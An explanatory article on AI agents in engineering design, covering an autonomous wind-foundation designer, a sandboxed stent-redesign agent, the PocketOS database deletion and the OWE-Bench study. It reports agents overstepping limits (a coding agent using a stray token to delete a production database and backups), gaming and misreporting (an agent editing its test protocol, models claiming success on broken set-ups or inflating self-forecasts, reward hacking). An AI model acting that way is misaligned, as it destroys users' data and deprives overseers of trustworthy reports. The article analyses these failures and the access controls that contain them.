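The system would still reject a foundation whose welds are about to crack, because separate hard limits apply whatever the score. Strength utilisation must not exceed 1.0, and fatigue damage, the share of a weld's fatigue life that waves and wind use up, must stay below a third over the 25-year design life. In effect, the calculation has to show that the welds would last 75 years. A design with a sub-score of 61 would therefore meet the fatigue limit but compare poorly with other foundations.

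The hard limits are the main check on safety, while the score mainly measures how attractive the project is. Capacity, steel and cost make up 70% of the score's weighting, and strength has no sub-score. Classification, by contrast, is mainly meant to verify a structure's strength and integrity and the reliability of its essential systems. The score also overlaps with the system's own objective, because the size optimiser minimises steel and the Automated Reviewer then rewards the candidate for using little of it, once directly and probably again through the cost.

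Scoring is a sensible way to sort concepts and takes only two to five minutes per candidate. Yu and colleagues go further and call the threshold "a faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment", so they would let the system explore thousands of new candidates and rely on the score to decide when to stop.

### Eleven projects and one submission

Part of the evidence for this claim comes from 11 earlier floating wind projects, with turbines from 2 to 20 MW. The researchers scored each project twice, once with the Automated Reviewer and once against published DNV rules. They call the second set of scores an independent regulatory review, but they did the scoring themselves, with no classification society involved.

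The two sets had a rank correlation of 0.717. A rank correlation is 1 if the projects are in the same order in both sets and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For 11 projects, a correlation of 0.717 means that a typical project's two ranks differ by two or three places. The estimate is very uncertain because there are so few projects, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

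Yu and colleagues also report that 89% of projects showed high agreement, meaning that both scores were at least 60 and no more than 15 points apart. That percentage is impossible with 11 projects, since 9 of 11 is 82% and 10 of 11 is 91%. They may have counted sub-scores instead, since 11 projects with five areas each give 55 pairs, and 49 of 55 is 89%. The definition is also generous. If the Automated Reviewer gave a project 86 and the rule-based review gave it 71, that would count as high agreement even though the first score passes the threshold and the second falls well short.

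The researchers had used the same 11 projects to calibrate the scoring formulas. A formula usually fits the cases used to calibrate it better than new ones, so a fair test would use projects left out of the calibration.

The threshold of 85 is the 90th percentile of scores among reference projects that had already passed regulatory review, so about nine in ten of these approved projects score below it. It may be a good target for a company that wants a leading design, but it can't mark the line between designs that a society would approve and designs that it would refuse. Finding that line would also require refused designs, and the reference projects included none.

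The other evidence is the submission to the China Classification Society. The researchers submitted the highest-scoring candidate, with 91 points, and it passed. That result is equally consistent with a true pass mark of 60, 85 or 90. It is also weak evidence that the 85-point gate is reliable, because a single submission would succeed half the time even if only half of all designs above 85 could win approval. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such designs would pass, the researchers would need about 29 consecutive approvals. They submitted no low-scoring design, so they couldn't learn whether the society would have approved one too.

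The approved design also differed slightly from the one that had scored 91. The panel raised three rounds of questions and suggested improvements, and the researchers answered with further analyses and revised the design. This is normal in such reviews and to the society's credit, but it means the approval covers the joint work of the AI Engineer, its makers and the panel.

Relying on the score for thousands of candidates would add another difficulty, because a search for the highest score tends to find designs that the score overrates along with those that are really good. Designs can then perform worse in conditions that the agent could not test, a drop known as the deployment gap. The hard limits reduce this danger but miss whatever the simulation misses. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that Zwind cannot fully resolve breaking waves or the slamming of water against the hull, which would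 require wave-basin tests or flow simulations that take an enormous amount of computing.

A much better test of the threshold would be to submit perhaps ten designs with scores from 50 to 95, without telling the panel the scores. The researchers consider it too expensive to submit every candidate, which is reasonable, but submitting ten would cost little compared with a foundation containing 5,000 tonnes of steel.

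### Answering the society's questions from the record

The panel's first round of questions covered the design's overall rationale and stability, the second covered strength and fatigue, and the third covered the moorings and extreme weather. The researchers answered using the system's audit trail, a record that lets an outsider reconstruct how the system reached a result.

It has three main parts. Logs list which tools the system ran, which settings it changed and how each run ended. The simulation input files are complete, so another engineer can rerun the simulations. A manifest lists a SHA-256 hash for each file, a short code computed from the file's contents. If somebody alters one wall thickness in an input file, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest.

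If the panel asks why the highest tension in a mooring line is so low, the researchers can trace the number in the report to the simulation that produced it, and then to the waves, wind and line properties in the input file. Yu and colleagues say this made their replies substantially faster, though they give no response times. The claim is plausible, because they would otherwise have to search through thousands of runs.

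The record also protects against convincing reports that have no calculation behind them. *StructureClaw* (2026), which describes agents for structural engineering, sets a formal rule that a written report never counts as evidence that an analysis took place and that every numerical claim needs a result in the record.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions that an auditor must be able to answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The AI Engineer's trail provides strong evidence on the first two because it includes the failed attempts and corrections as well as the final run. A record of only the successful run would omit, for instance, that a brace had failed six times and passed after the system loosened a tolerance.

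Its answer on trustworthiness is weaker. Nian and colleagues rank records from least to most trustworthy: those that anyone can change unnoticed, those that permit only additions, those in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one, and those that are digitally signed. A hash manifest reliably reveals a changed file only if nobody can replace the manifest too. Lodging a signed copy with the classification society at the start of the review would largely solve this.

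Nian and colleagues also show that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If a company requires an engineer to approve the sea conditions before optimisation starts, the log needs a field for that approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers also log an agent's rejected plans and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions.

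This last point matters because the AI Engineer's solvers return the same stress for the same input file, but the language model's replanning can vary from run to run. A second attempt at the same brief might therefore end in a different foundation. Yu and colleagues recommend several runs with different random seeds for regulatory submissions, although their headline figures come from single solver runs.

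Other simulation agents show the limits of careful logging. The system in *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) keeps the request, the generated inputs, the repairs and the simulator logs, but doesn't link every input value to its origin. An auditor may therefore be unable to tell whether a number came from the user, a default setting or the language model's guess. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026) describes how different agents can make different acceptable choices, and get different results, when a request leaves a modelling assumption open. Even a complete log can't show which choice was right. For the foundation, the trail can show that the simulation used a wave height of 23 metres, but someone still has to know whether that height is right for the site.

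### What stayed with people

People did substantial work before and after the autonomous run. Connecting the tools and calibrating the Automated Reviewer took the equivalent of about three months' work by one specialist. People also chose the rules, supplied the site data, submitted the documents and replied to the panel. Detailed design and construction remain entirely human tasks, and the system doesn't yet produce weld maps, weld inspection schedules or plans for lifting the parts in the shipyard.

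During the run, experts could intervene between any two phases. They could inspect the intermediate results, change the priority of a constraint, or freeze part of the structure so that the optimiser wouldn't change it. This is a good time for a check because the next phase hasn't yet built on the results. However, the system can run through all four phases without one.

There should be a mandatory stop for human review at the end of Phase I. If the language model recorded a 50-year wave of 13 metres instead of 23, the optimiser would remove steel that the structure needs to withstand the real waves. The lighter design would still meet the hard limits as calculated, and would probably score higher. The society's panel might well notice the error, since it asked about the design basis in its first round. But an engineer who knows the site could catch it in minutes, before the system had designed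 anything.

Yu and colleagues hold that the engineer who submits a design remains ultimately accountable for it, and they describe the AI system as a "computational collaborator" rather than a legal author. They also want classification societies to address the disclosure of AI authorship. Their protocol provided for withdrawing the application if the certificate would obscure the AI's part in the work.

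Naming the submitting engineer would tell an investigator whom to ask if the foundation failed. Approval wouldn't shift responsibility to the classification society, which does not guarantee safety even for ships that have passed the full process. But an engineer can submit a dossier without having directed the work behind it, and the rules on responsible charge require licensed engineers to do more than sign at the end. The submitters here included the leaders of the TuQiang project, who were unusually well placed to judge the result. Yu and colleagues hope that such systems will let smaller teams explore thousands of concepts, and in a small team the engineer who submits a foundation may never have designed one.

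## A redesigned stent and a deleted database: what an agent may change

The AI Engineer could loosen a solver's tolerance when a calculation failed. The agent in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, by Alexandra Starostina, Alexander Hermann and colleagues in Germany, could adjust about 1,650 values describing a stent's shape, but it could not change the simulation, the limits or the score. Seven months earlier, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS had deleted the company's live database using a key that nobody had meant it to use. Both agents ran on leading models of their time, and the two cases differed mainly in what each agent could access.

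### A stent with 1,650 adjustable values

A stent is a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed vessel open. It is crimped onto a balloon and guided to the narrowing, where inflating the balloon opens the stent's zigzag struts. The bends in the struts, called crowns, take most of the strain. This stent is made of magnesium, which gradually dissolves in the body but tolerates less stretching than the alloys of permanent stents. Whether it expands without damage therefore depends largely on the strain in the crowns.

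The agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, had to lower the 90th percentile of the strains in the 60 crowns. Only six crowns can exceed that value, so the agent had to reduce the strain in nearly all the crowns. The new stent also had to be as wide inside as the original once expanded, shorten no more as it opened, and use no more metal. The agent could run up to 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design.

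The agent lowered the strain measure by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085, and three quarters of that reduction came from its first three designs. It made the straight legs between the crowns a fifth longer and moved metal from the shoulders of the crowns to the places that bent most. Most of its designs used two or three crown shapes, each repeated around the stent. Such a design can be described with 27 to 40 numbers, and the agent did not tune 1,650 values one by one.

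Starostina and colleagues gave the same original design and the same number of simulations to Tosca, an industrial program that shifts points on the surface of a part to relieve stress. Tosca had improved the design by 10% at its third simulation, then made no further gains. The peak stress on the surfaces it could move, which it was set to minimize, kept falling and ended 39% lower, but strain built up in small patches that it could not change. The researchers say an expert using different settings might well get better results from Tosca. It did better when it started from a design that GPT-6 Astra had proposed in a single reply, ending 20% below the original.

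The model calls cost $19, not counting computing time, software licences or the work of the people who prepared the problem. Only one run tested the finished system on the stent, so another run might do better or worse than 32%.

### Who controlled what

| Part of the work | Who controlled it | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Which features may change, and how far | Researchers | Ask for more, for a later run |
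| Loads, material, mesh and solver settings | Researchers | Read a description |
| Objective, limits and scoring script | Researchers, before the first model call | Read the rules and the verdicts |
| Simulation results | A fixed program | Read them and analyse them with its own code |
| Design files | Agent | Write and submit them |

The agent worked in a sandbox without a network connection. It could read the results and the design code but write only to its own folder. It submitted each design file with its reasons and a prediction of the outcome, and a program outside the sandbox then simulated and scored the part.

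Nobody approved anything during the run, which took 35 hours from the first simulation to the last. People controlled the agent beforehand by deciding what it could change, which let them leave it alone while it worked.

The researchers did give the agent more freedom, but only between runs. In early pilot sessions it could change four settings shared by the whole stent, and later it could edit individual crowns. It then asked for "localized, smoothly blended shoulder reinforcement", and the researchers added adjustable bumps along the crown edges before the next session. Such a pause gives someone time to check that a new control can't produce a part that is impossible to make or give the agent an easy way to raise its score.

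### Reasons for keeping the test out of the agent's hands

Göpfert and colleagues argued for separating design from testing on general grounds. Starostina and colleagues ran into several practical reasons for it.

In a side test, six language models had to write a simulation set-up themselves. The task was to shape a bar so that it strained as little as possible when pulled, and the right answer, a uniform bar, was known in advance. Qwen 3.5, the weakest of the six, produced a working study in one of nine sessions. In five, its starting design never ran. In the other three, it accepted a set-up that ran but measured something else, and it reported success, so somebody who read only the final reports would have counted these sessions as successes. One set-up used a material that could not deform permanently, one had a pulling force of zero, and one produced no strain at all.

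The other five models set up the task correctly in 10 of 11 sessions. The test is therefore strong evidence against letting a weak model write its own set-up. The evidence is weaker for the best models, although a bar is far simpler than a stent, so there are fewer ways to set it up incorrectly.

A badly worded limit can also reward a useless change. The original stent is 38.7 mm long and shortens by 1.33 mm, or 3.4%, when it expands. If a 41 mm stent shortens by the same 1.33 mm, the percentage drops to 3.2%, although the stent behaves no better. In the pilot sessions, the model lengthened the stent in two of its three replies, so the researchers set the limit in millimetres. They also counted every failed simulation against the budget, so an agent gained nothing by proposing designs that broke the software.

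These measures don't remove flaws in the simulation. Three fixed points keep the simulated stent from sliding and put artificial load on the six nearest crowns. When the model received the same numbers without being told they described a stent, it moved a link away from one of those crowns. This avoided the artificial load but brought no improvement, and it increased the shortening by 66%. The researchers caught such cases with a second score that ignored the six crowns.

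Like the test, the results need protection. In one experiment, Starostina and colleagues secretly swapped results between similar crowns, so that the data looked plausible but showed the strain on the wrong crowns. The agent then had to predict which crowns in its next designs would be the most strained. Of its 18 predictions, 14 were among the five most strained crowns in the false data, and only one was among the five that were actually most strained. An agent that follows results this closely can produce good designs, but a corrupted results file would mislead it without any obvious sign.

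In a smaller problem with a single crown, one agent did change the rules of its own test. The agent, running on Qwen 3.5, followed a false objection from a reviewing agent, edited the study's protocol and left the official study. The researchers excluded the session from their comparison. After the first session on this problem, they told every agent not to edit the protocol, but an instruction is a weaker barrier than a read-only file.

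### A model the agent never saw

The simulation in the loop covered only the expansion of the stent, not the crimping beforehand or the damage that builds up when metal bends one way and then the other. Dirk Steglich, a researcher at the same institute as several of the authors, ran the original and one redesign through a fuller model that includes both. The agent had never seen this model, which took 39 hours to simulate the redesign.

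The redesign tested in the fuller model came from the pilot sessions and had scored 25% better than the original in the loop. Nobody tested the later design, which had a 32% gain, in the fuller model. After crimping and expansion, the pilot redesign was 14% better than the original by the same measure of crown strain. The gain shrank by almost half but remained, even though the fuller model used a different magnesium alloy. Damage at the worst spot was 63% lower at full expansion and reached the critical level at a larger diameter.

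The redesign also made some things worse. Tiny voids began to merge in 8.6% of the stent's metal, up from 7.0%, because the new design spread the strain over more material. Crimping took about 16% more force, and the tips of facing crowns touched when the stent was fully closed. The agent's score did not penalize any of these effects, and its limits did not rule them out.

Somebody who knows stents has to decide whether much less damage at the worst spot is worth slightly more damage overall. In its closing summary of its best design, the agent rightly cautioned that the results "are not a fracture, fatigue, or clinical validation".

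### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate area for testing changes. Customers used the production environment, and the hosting company Railway stored its data. When a login did not match, the agent set out to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage.

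To do this, the agent needed an API token, which gives a program access to a service much as a password does for a person. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses, but it also gave full control of the account. The agent deleted the volume that held the production database with a single command, which also erased the backups. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

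On Saturday morning, people came to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday from copies it kept elsewhere. Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and most of that time was apparently spent reaching someone who could use those copies.

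Railway's reply confirms the main facts. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the same command and says the agent found the token on the user's machine. Why the agent ran the command is less certain. Crane asked it to explain and published the answer as a confession. In it, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A language model composes such an explanation after the event, and the explanation may not match what led to the command. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but quotes neither.

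The agent operated under written safety rules. The one it quoted in its confession forbade destructive "git commands", which act on a project's stored code. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so an agent could have obeyed that rule and still deleted the database. Crane concludes that written instructions are only advice and that the services an agent uses have to enforce the limits.

Instructions can still be useful if somebody checks whether the agent followed them. In one of Starostina and colleagues' smaller problems, agents were told to optimise a plate without solving its equations themselves, although they could easily have done so in their sandbox. The researchers scanned all 746 programs the agents wrote, read the 13 that looked suspicious and found no violations.

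### One control for each step

| What happened | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent began running commands to fix the login | A person who approved every command and understood this one |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | No keys in files that the agent can read |
| It sent a command to Railway | A sandbox without network access |
| Railway accepted the token | A token that can change only web addresses |
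| Railway deleted the volume at once | Confirmation by a person, or a delay with the option to undo |
| The backups disappeared too | Backups that the same token cannot delete |

Approving every command is the least dependable of these. The deletion command identified the volume by a string beginning "3d2c42fb", and a tired developer could not have told from the string whether the volume belonged to staging or production.

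A network block would not have depended on anyone's attention. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes a mode that runs commands automatically without network access and a setting that prompts a person before each command. Crane does not say whether PocketOS used either.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict its tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that users could limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment, but admits that the creation process did not make this option obvious. Crane was therefore wrong that no restrictions existed, but right that tokens could not be restricted by operation. This missing restriction was important because even the narrowest token might not have prevented the deletion. PocketOS presumably needed to manage the web addresses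 of its live service, and a token for the production environment could probably still have deleted the production volume.

A delay before deletion would have been the least burdensome fix. When a person deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before removing the data, but when a program sent the same request, Railway deleted the data immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to programs and to the backups. The delay adds no approval prompts and leaves the agent's permissions unchanged, yet it gives people time to reverse a mistake like the one at PocketOS.

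Other companies have had similar accidents. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that an agent from Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Fortune (2026) describes how a small set-up mistake on engineer Alexey Grigorev's new laptop led Claude Code to treat a live website as a duplicate and destroy it. Grigorev recovered the data with help from the hosting provider. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, reports that in July 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Such reports can't show how often accidents happen, because people rarely write about the sessions that went well.

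### Rules for an agent's access

The principle of least privilege is to give an agent only the access its task requires. The agent designing the bicycle pedal could write to its own design folder and read the load case, but could not access the release system or purchasing. How far a company can restrict access depends on its suppliers. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, explains that anyone with the password to a Prisma Postgres database can read and change all of it, because the password can't be limited to certain tables or to reading. Datta wrote this after a break-in at Railway in October 2026, in which an intruder may have obtained passwords and keys that customers had stored there.

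An agent should also have separate credentials, so that the company can restrict or cancel its access without locking out a person. Cloudflare goes further and keeps the keys away from the agent. A program outside the sandbox adds the key after the agent sends its request. With this setup, the agent at PocketOS would have had no token to find. The outside program must still refuse dangerous requests, or it will add a valid key to a deletion request.

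Railway now offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens and covers only the projects the user selects. But since September 2026, an agent can also connect through the existing login on a person's computer, which is more convenient (Railway, *Changelog #0306*, 2026). Railway's set-up page advertises a one-command installation that leaves the agent "signed in as you". If that agent deletes something, the records may show only the person's name, which makes it harder to tell whether the person or the agent did it.

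Tests and reference data should be read-only for the agent, as they were in the stent study. Railway's tool for restoring a database to an earlier state similarly leaves the original unchanged and creates a separate copy, so an agent can try a repair without risking the data it is trying to save.

A person should confirm any irreversible action through a channel the agent can't operate. Crane suggests a text message or typing the name of the volume, although an agent could type the name too. Cosmic cites research by Anthropic in which only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 tool calls would need about four confirmations, few enough that a person might read each one.

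The request for confirmation has to come from the system that holds the data. If the agent at PocketOS believed it was deleting a test volume, it would have had no reason to ask. In manufacturing, the equivalent step is ordering a mould or releasing a drawing to a supplier. A 48-hour wait would only delay the pedal, but nobody can restore a block of steel cut to the wrong shape.

### The cost in speed and freedom

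Limits on access can save time if they replace approvals. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than others because they ask for approval only when they need to leave the sandbox. Cursor sells the product, but its figure is consistent with how people respond to frequent prompts. Resilient Cyber, citing Anthropic's research, reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, and experienced users more than 40%. Many of these users have already given up the approvals that a sandbox would replace.

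In the stent study, people have to write a list of adjustable features, with ranges and rules, for every new part. Starostina and colleagues describe this as the most laborious step in preparing a problem. The list also restricts what the agent can find. Because the number of rings and crowns was fixed, the agent could not have proposed a different kind of stent. That restriction is acceptable in detailed design, but not at the concept stage, when a company wants to compare different solutions.

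At the end of its run, the agent's first request was for separate control over the width of the legs. Tosca, which had that control, had thinned the legs from 0.86 mm by an average of 0.24 mm when it improved the model's earlier design. The request was probably a good one, and with that control the agent's best stent might have been better. Waiting for the next run adds relatively little time when each simulation takes two hours, but the same wait could take up most of the day for a coding agent that can try a change in seconds.

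The agent also proposed refining the simulation mesh and varying the supports to see whether its result held. An engineer would ask for the same checks. A company could allow them as extra simulations that leave the official score unchanged, so that the agent can look for problems with the test without being able to change it.

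## Aircraft, buildings and CAD parts: can agents judge their own designs?

An agent that can look for problems with a test can also look for problems with its own design. If it did this reliably, an engineer could trust its judgment that a pedal was ready for the test rig and save days of checking. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents are reliable enough for this. They gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, scored the finished work on cases the agents had never seen, and asked each model how well it thought it had done.

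### How the benchmark works

The researchers' company, Mercor, recruited specialists with a master's degree or doctorate in their field, at least ten years' experience, or both. They wrote eight tasks in software, five in physical engineering, six in machine learning and seven in scientific computing. Every model attempted every task eight times, for a total of 2,912 trials. Attempts could last 4 to 18 hours, depending on the task.

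The agent starts with a simple solution, documentation, and some data, examples or tests. There is no pass mark, so it has to decide what to test, which version to submit and when to stop. After the last submission, the benchmark freezes the agent's files, and a separate offline program called the verifier scores them on hidden cases. The verifier runs the code, compares shapes or simulates the product, and does not use a language model as a judge.

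To make the tasks comparable, Cole and colleagues convert each result into a score:

score = (r − b) / (c − b), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here r is the result, b is usually what the starting solution achieves, and c is a ceiling that estimates the best attainable result. A score of 0.5, or 50 points, means the agent covered half the distance from the starting solution to the ceiling. For the CAD tasks, the ceiling is an exact copy of the part. For the concrete buildings, it is a frame 0.37% cheaper than the best design anyone has found.

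Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average, 54.6 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 44.2. In physical engineering they were closer, at 59.6 and 57.3, and the weakest model, Inkling, scored 1.1. The low scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the tasks. Only 26 of the roughly 400 tasks that passed the automated checks were included in the benchmark, and the researchers rejected any task on which a leading model already got two thirds of the way to the ceiling. The scores therefore don't measure performance on typical engineering work.

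### An aircraft, ten buildings and three kinds of CAD part

The aircraft task comes closest to designing a whole product. Its brief, based on the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' Design/Build/Fly competition, calls for an electric aircraft. The agent receives a working design, a parts catalogue and the autopilot's code. It has up to eight hours to measure parts with a limited number of bench tests, write its own physics models and make twelve practice flights. It can't run the grading simulator, which flies the submitted aircraft 34 times on three missions, varying the wind, the build and the behaviour of the mechanisms. In 112 attempts by the 14 models, only one design, by Fable 5.2, reached the score ceiling.

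In the concrete task, the agent improves a procedure for sizing building frames. The verifier then applies the procedure to ten hidden buildings of 6 to 20 storeys, which differ in shape, materials, use and exposure to wind. A frame earns points for low cost only if it passes structural and detailing checks under the Brazilian concrete standard, so an agent can't score by leaving out steel that the building needs.

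In the three CAD tasks, the agent writes programs that reconstruct parts as editable CAD models. One task starts from drawings without dimensions, another from noisy 3D scans, and the third from calibrated drawings of free-form parts. As with the buildings, the programs have to work on inputs the agent hasn't seen. Similarly, a pedal has to work after its release, when riders do things that nobody simulated.

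### The gap between practice and hidden cases

Cole and colleagues also scored the submissions on the cases the agents could see, using the same formula. The deployment gap is the difference between the two scores:

G = D − H

D is the score on the provided cases and H is the score on the hidden ones. The researchers could calculate the gap between them for 21 of the 26 tasks. The gap averaged 17.6 points across those 21 tasks and 13.0 points across the ones in physical engineering.

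| Task | How the provided cases relate to the hidden ones | Average hidden score | Deployment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete buildings | Drawn in the same way | 24.8 | 3.1 |
| Parts from scans | Come with their answers | 26.0 | 10.3 |
| Electric aircraft | Differ by design | 29.1 | 13.2 |
| Free-form parts | Come with their answers | 29.6 | 19.2 |
| Parts from drawings | Come with their answers | 21.5 | 19.3 |

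The gap grows when the hidden cases require something that the provided ones do not. The practice buildings resemble the hidden buildings, so a procedure that saves money on one set tends to save money on the other. For the CAD parts, the agent has the correct shapes of the examples and can adjust its program until it reproduces them, whether or not the program can read other drawings. In an extreme case, one machine learning task required a way to detect bearing faults that also works on unfamiliar machines. Every submission scored perfectly on the provided data, and the gap was 66.9 points.

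But an engineer can't predict the gap between scores on the provided and hidden cases just from knowing how the cases were chosen. The gap averaged 10.6 points when both sets came from the same source and 23.8 when they were deliberately different, but the second average drops to 9.0 without the bearing task and a similar one on satellite images. In a software task about compressing database changes, the gap was 54.3 points even though both sets contained the same kind of cases.

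The small gap of 3.1 points on the buildings probably understates how much weaker the agents' procedures were on unfamiliar buildings. For six models, the researchers compared the agents' gap with that of the best-known designs on the same two sets of buildings. The agents' gap was about 11 points wider, and about half of that difference was associated with building size, which had more influence in the hidden set.

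### A perfect score on the examples

The two scores can differ widely, as they did for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Its best attempt at the drawing task rebuilt an example flange and an example bracket exactly, scoring 1.00 on each. It then received drawings of a hidden flange and a hidden bracket. On the flange, it made the outline too large and cut back the top edge, scoring 0.14. The hidden bracket had a leaning upright, but Argon's program produced a short, straight block, scoring 0.00.

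For these four parts, D is 1.00 and H is the average of 0.14 and 0.00, or 0.07, so the gap is 0.93, or 93 points. The researchers picked these parts as an illustration, and the gap is usually much smaller. Still, an engineer who had watched the program convert the two examples would have had good reason to approve it. The hidden parts were the same kinds of parts as the examples but had details that the examples didn't test.

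Across all tasks, Argon's gap was 35 points, about twice the median of the other models. It ranked first on the example parts in both the drawing and scan tasks, but seventh and eighth on the hidden parts. A company that chose its design agent by watching demonstrations on familiar parts might well have picked Argon.

In 14 of Argon's 16 submissions for these two tasks, the program checked the solid it had built against the drawing or scan and used the result to choose or repair the shape. Such checks help. When the researchers disabled them in 16 programs by GPT-6.1 Sol, the hidden score fell by 26 points and the score on the examples fell by 47, so the gap between the two scores narrowed even though the programs got worse. A small gap is therefore not a useful goal in itself, because a program that fails on everything has no gap.

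### Forecasts 21 points too high

Cole and colleagues showed each model the instructions and the log of its own run, and asked it to predict both scores. All 14 models overestimated the hidden score, by 21 points on average. Beam 1.0 came closest, overestimating by 13 points, and Argon was furthest off, overestimating by 40.

The models also gave an 80% interval for each run, a range that should contain the true score eight times out of ten. The intervals contained the true score in 55% of runs. In 44%, the true score was below the interval, so nearly all the misses were overestimates.

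The agents predicted their scores on the provided cases fairly well, coming within 5 points on 14 tasks. On those same tasks, they expected to score about 7 points lower on the hidden cases, but they scored 20 points lower. The agents had been told how provided and hidden cases differed and asked to name the main risk. In half of the runs, the agent named a risk that its work would not carry over to new cases, yet the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated. An engineer who reads a sensible caveat in an agent's report therefore shouldn't assume that the agent's numbers account for it.

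The models made these forecasts after the run, in a single reply and without tools, which may have put them at a disadvantage. But the estimates that agents made while still working were no better, at 25 points too high. A more important limitation is that no engineers made the same forecasts, and people who had seen only the practice buildings might also have been too optimistic. The results show that an agent's forecast is a poor basis for a release, but they don't show that an engineer's forecast would be better.

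An agent can also mistake a flaw in its set-up for a result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from the research group Epoch AI, which tried to hand some of its work to AI models. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set a token budget, which limits how much text a model can process. The budget was so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

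### More checking of the same cases

Cole and colleagues tested whether telling agents to check more carefully would help, using 192 finished submissions from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Half were procedures for the concrete buildings, and half came from a software task about arranging a program in memory. For each submission, two new runs of the same model each had one more hour to improve it. One run received a neutral instruction. The other was told to compare every change with the original on the provided cases, and to keep the original if nothing was better.

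The agents followed the instruction, resubmitting the original unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% under the neutral instruction. But their hidden scores didn't improve (the difference was −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 1.7). Across both instructions, 92 runs ended with a worse submission than they had started with. In 80 of these, the agents' own checks showed no problem, because the score on the provided cases had held steady or risen.

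This experiment covers only two tasks, and on the buildings the provided cases were already a fairly good guide to the hidden ones. It also tested more checking on the same cases rather than a search for new ones. The researchers' study of failed attempts suggests that new cases would matter more. In five of the seven tasks where the provided cases were the worst guide, the main failure was that the agent never tested on cases like the hidden ones. On one data-storage task, for example, Opus never tested an unusually large first batch, of a million rows, at full size.

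### Choosing the better of two designs

Agents are much better at judging which of their designs is best. The score on the provided cases overstates how good a design is, but it still helps show which designs are better. For each model and task, the researchers chose the attempt with the highest provided score from eight attempts. On average, its hidden score was 6.4 points above that of a random attempt, about half of what a perfect choice would have gained.

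The benefit was larger in physical engineering, at 10.4 points. For the aircraft, a random attempt scored 29.1, the attempt with the best provided score reached 50.1, and the best attempt in hindsight reached 54.4. The researchers calculated the aircraft's provided score because the agents couldn't do so directly. The advantage remained when the researchers flew each aircraft another 170 times under new conditions and applied the concrete procedures to 16 new buildings.

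Within a single run, the agent itself decides which design to hand in, and it usually chooses well. Its final submission scored less than 2 points below its best one. The gap was largest on the aircraft, where some agents kept working past their best design and handed in a worse one.

An engineer can't correct for the gap as they would with a bathroom scale, by subtracting 18 points from every agent's result, because it ranged from slightly below zero to about 70 points depending on the task. The provided score was least useful for choosing between attempts on the tasks where the gap was largest. On the CAD tasks, Argon's attempt with the best provided score did no better on the hidden parts than an attempt chosen at random.

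An agent's best version of a design may still not be good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of model capabilities. In an earlier round, Hong and colleagues report, the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had handed it in. Epoch's tasks are very different from mechanical design, but an engineer who lets an agent pick its best axle still has to decide whether that axle is good enough.

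### When an agent considers the work finished

Opus 5.5's decision to stop depended heavily on the deadline, so it may not show that the agent considered the design ready. Cole and colleagues told Opus that it had four hours for the aircraft in some runs and eight in others. Given four hours, it typically stopped after about one. Given eight, it scored 14.3 points higher, although 38 of the 48 runs still finished within four hours. When the researchers allowed sixteen hours, Opus worked for nearly nine on average and gained another 10.8 points.

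Opus paced itself by spreading its twelve practice flights over more time when it had a later deadline. After using them all, it generally judged further changes not worthwhile because it could no longer test them. This was a sensible way to plan, but it meant that the aircraft Opus submitted after an hour was finished only relative to its four-hour limit and could still have been improved a good deal. GLM-5.3, a weaker model, worked for about an hour and a half whether it had eight hours or sixteen.

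### Why cheating rarely paid

An agent could also raise its score without doing the engineering, which is called reward hacking. Cole and colleagues found attempts in 38 of the 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3%. They counted a trial only if the agent's commands showed what it was trying to do. Language models read every trial and people checked each case included in the count, so the figure probably contains few false alarms but may omit attempts that no model flagged.

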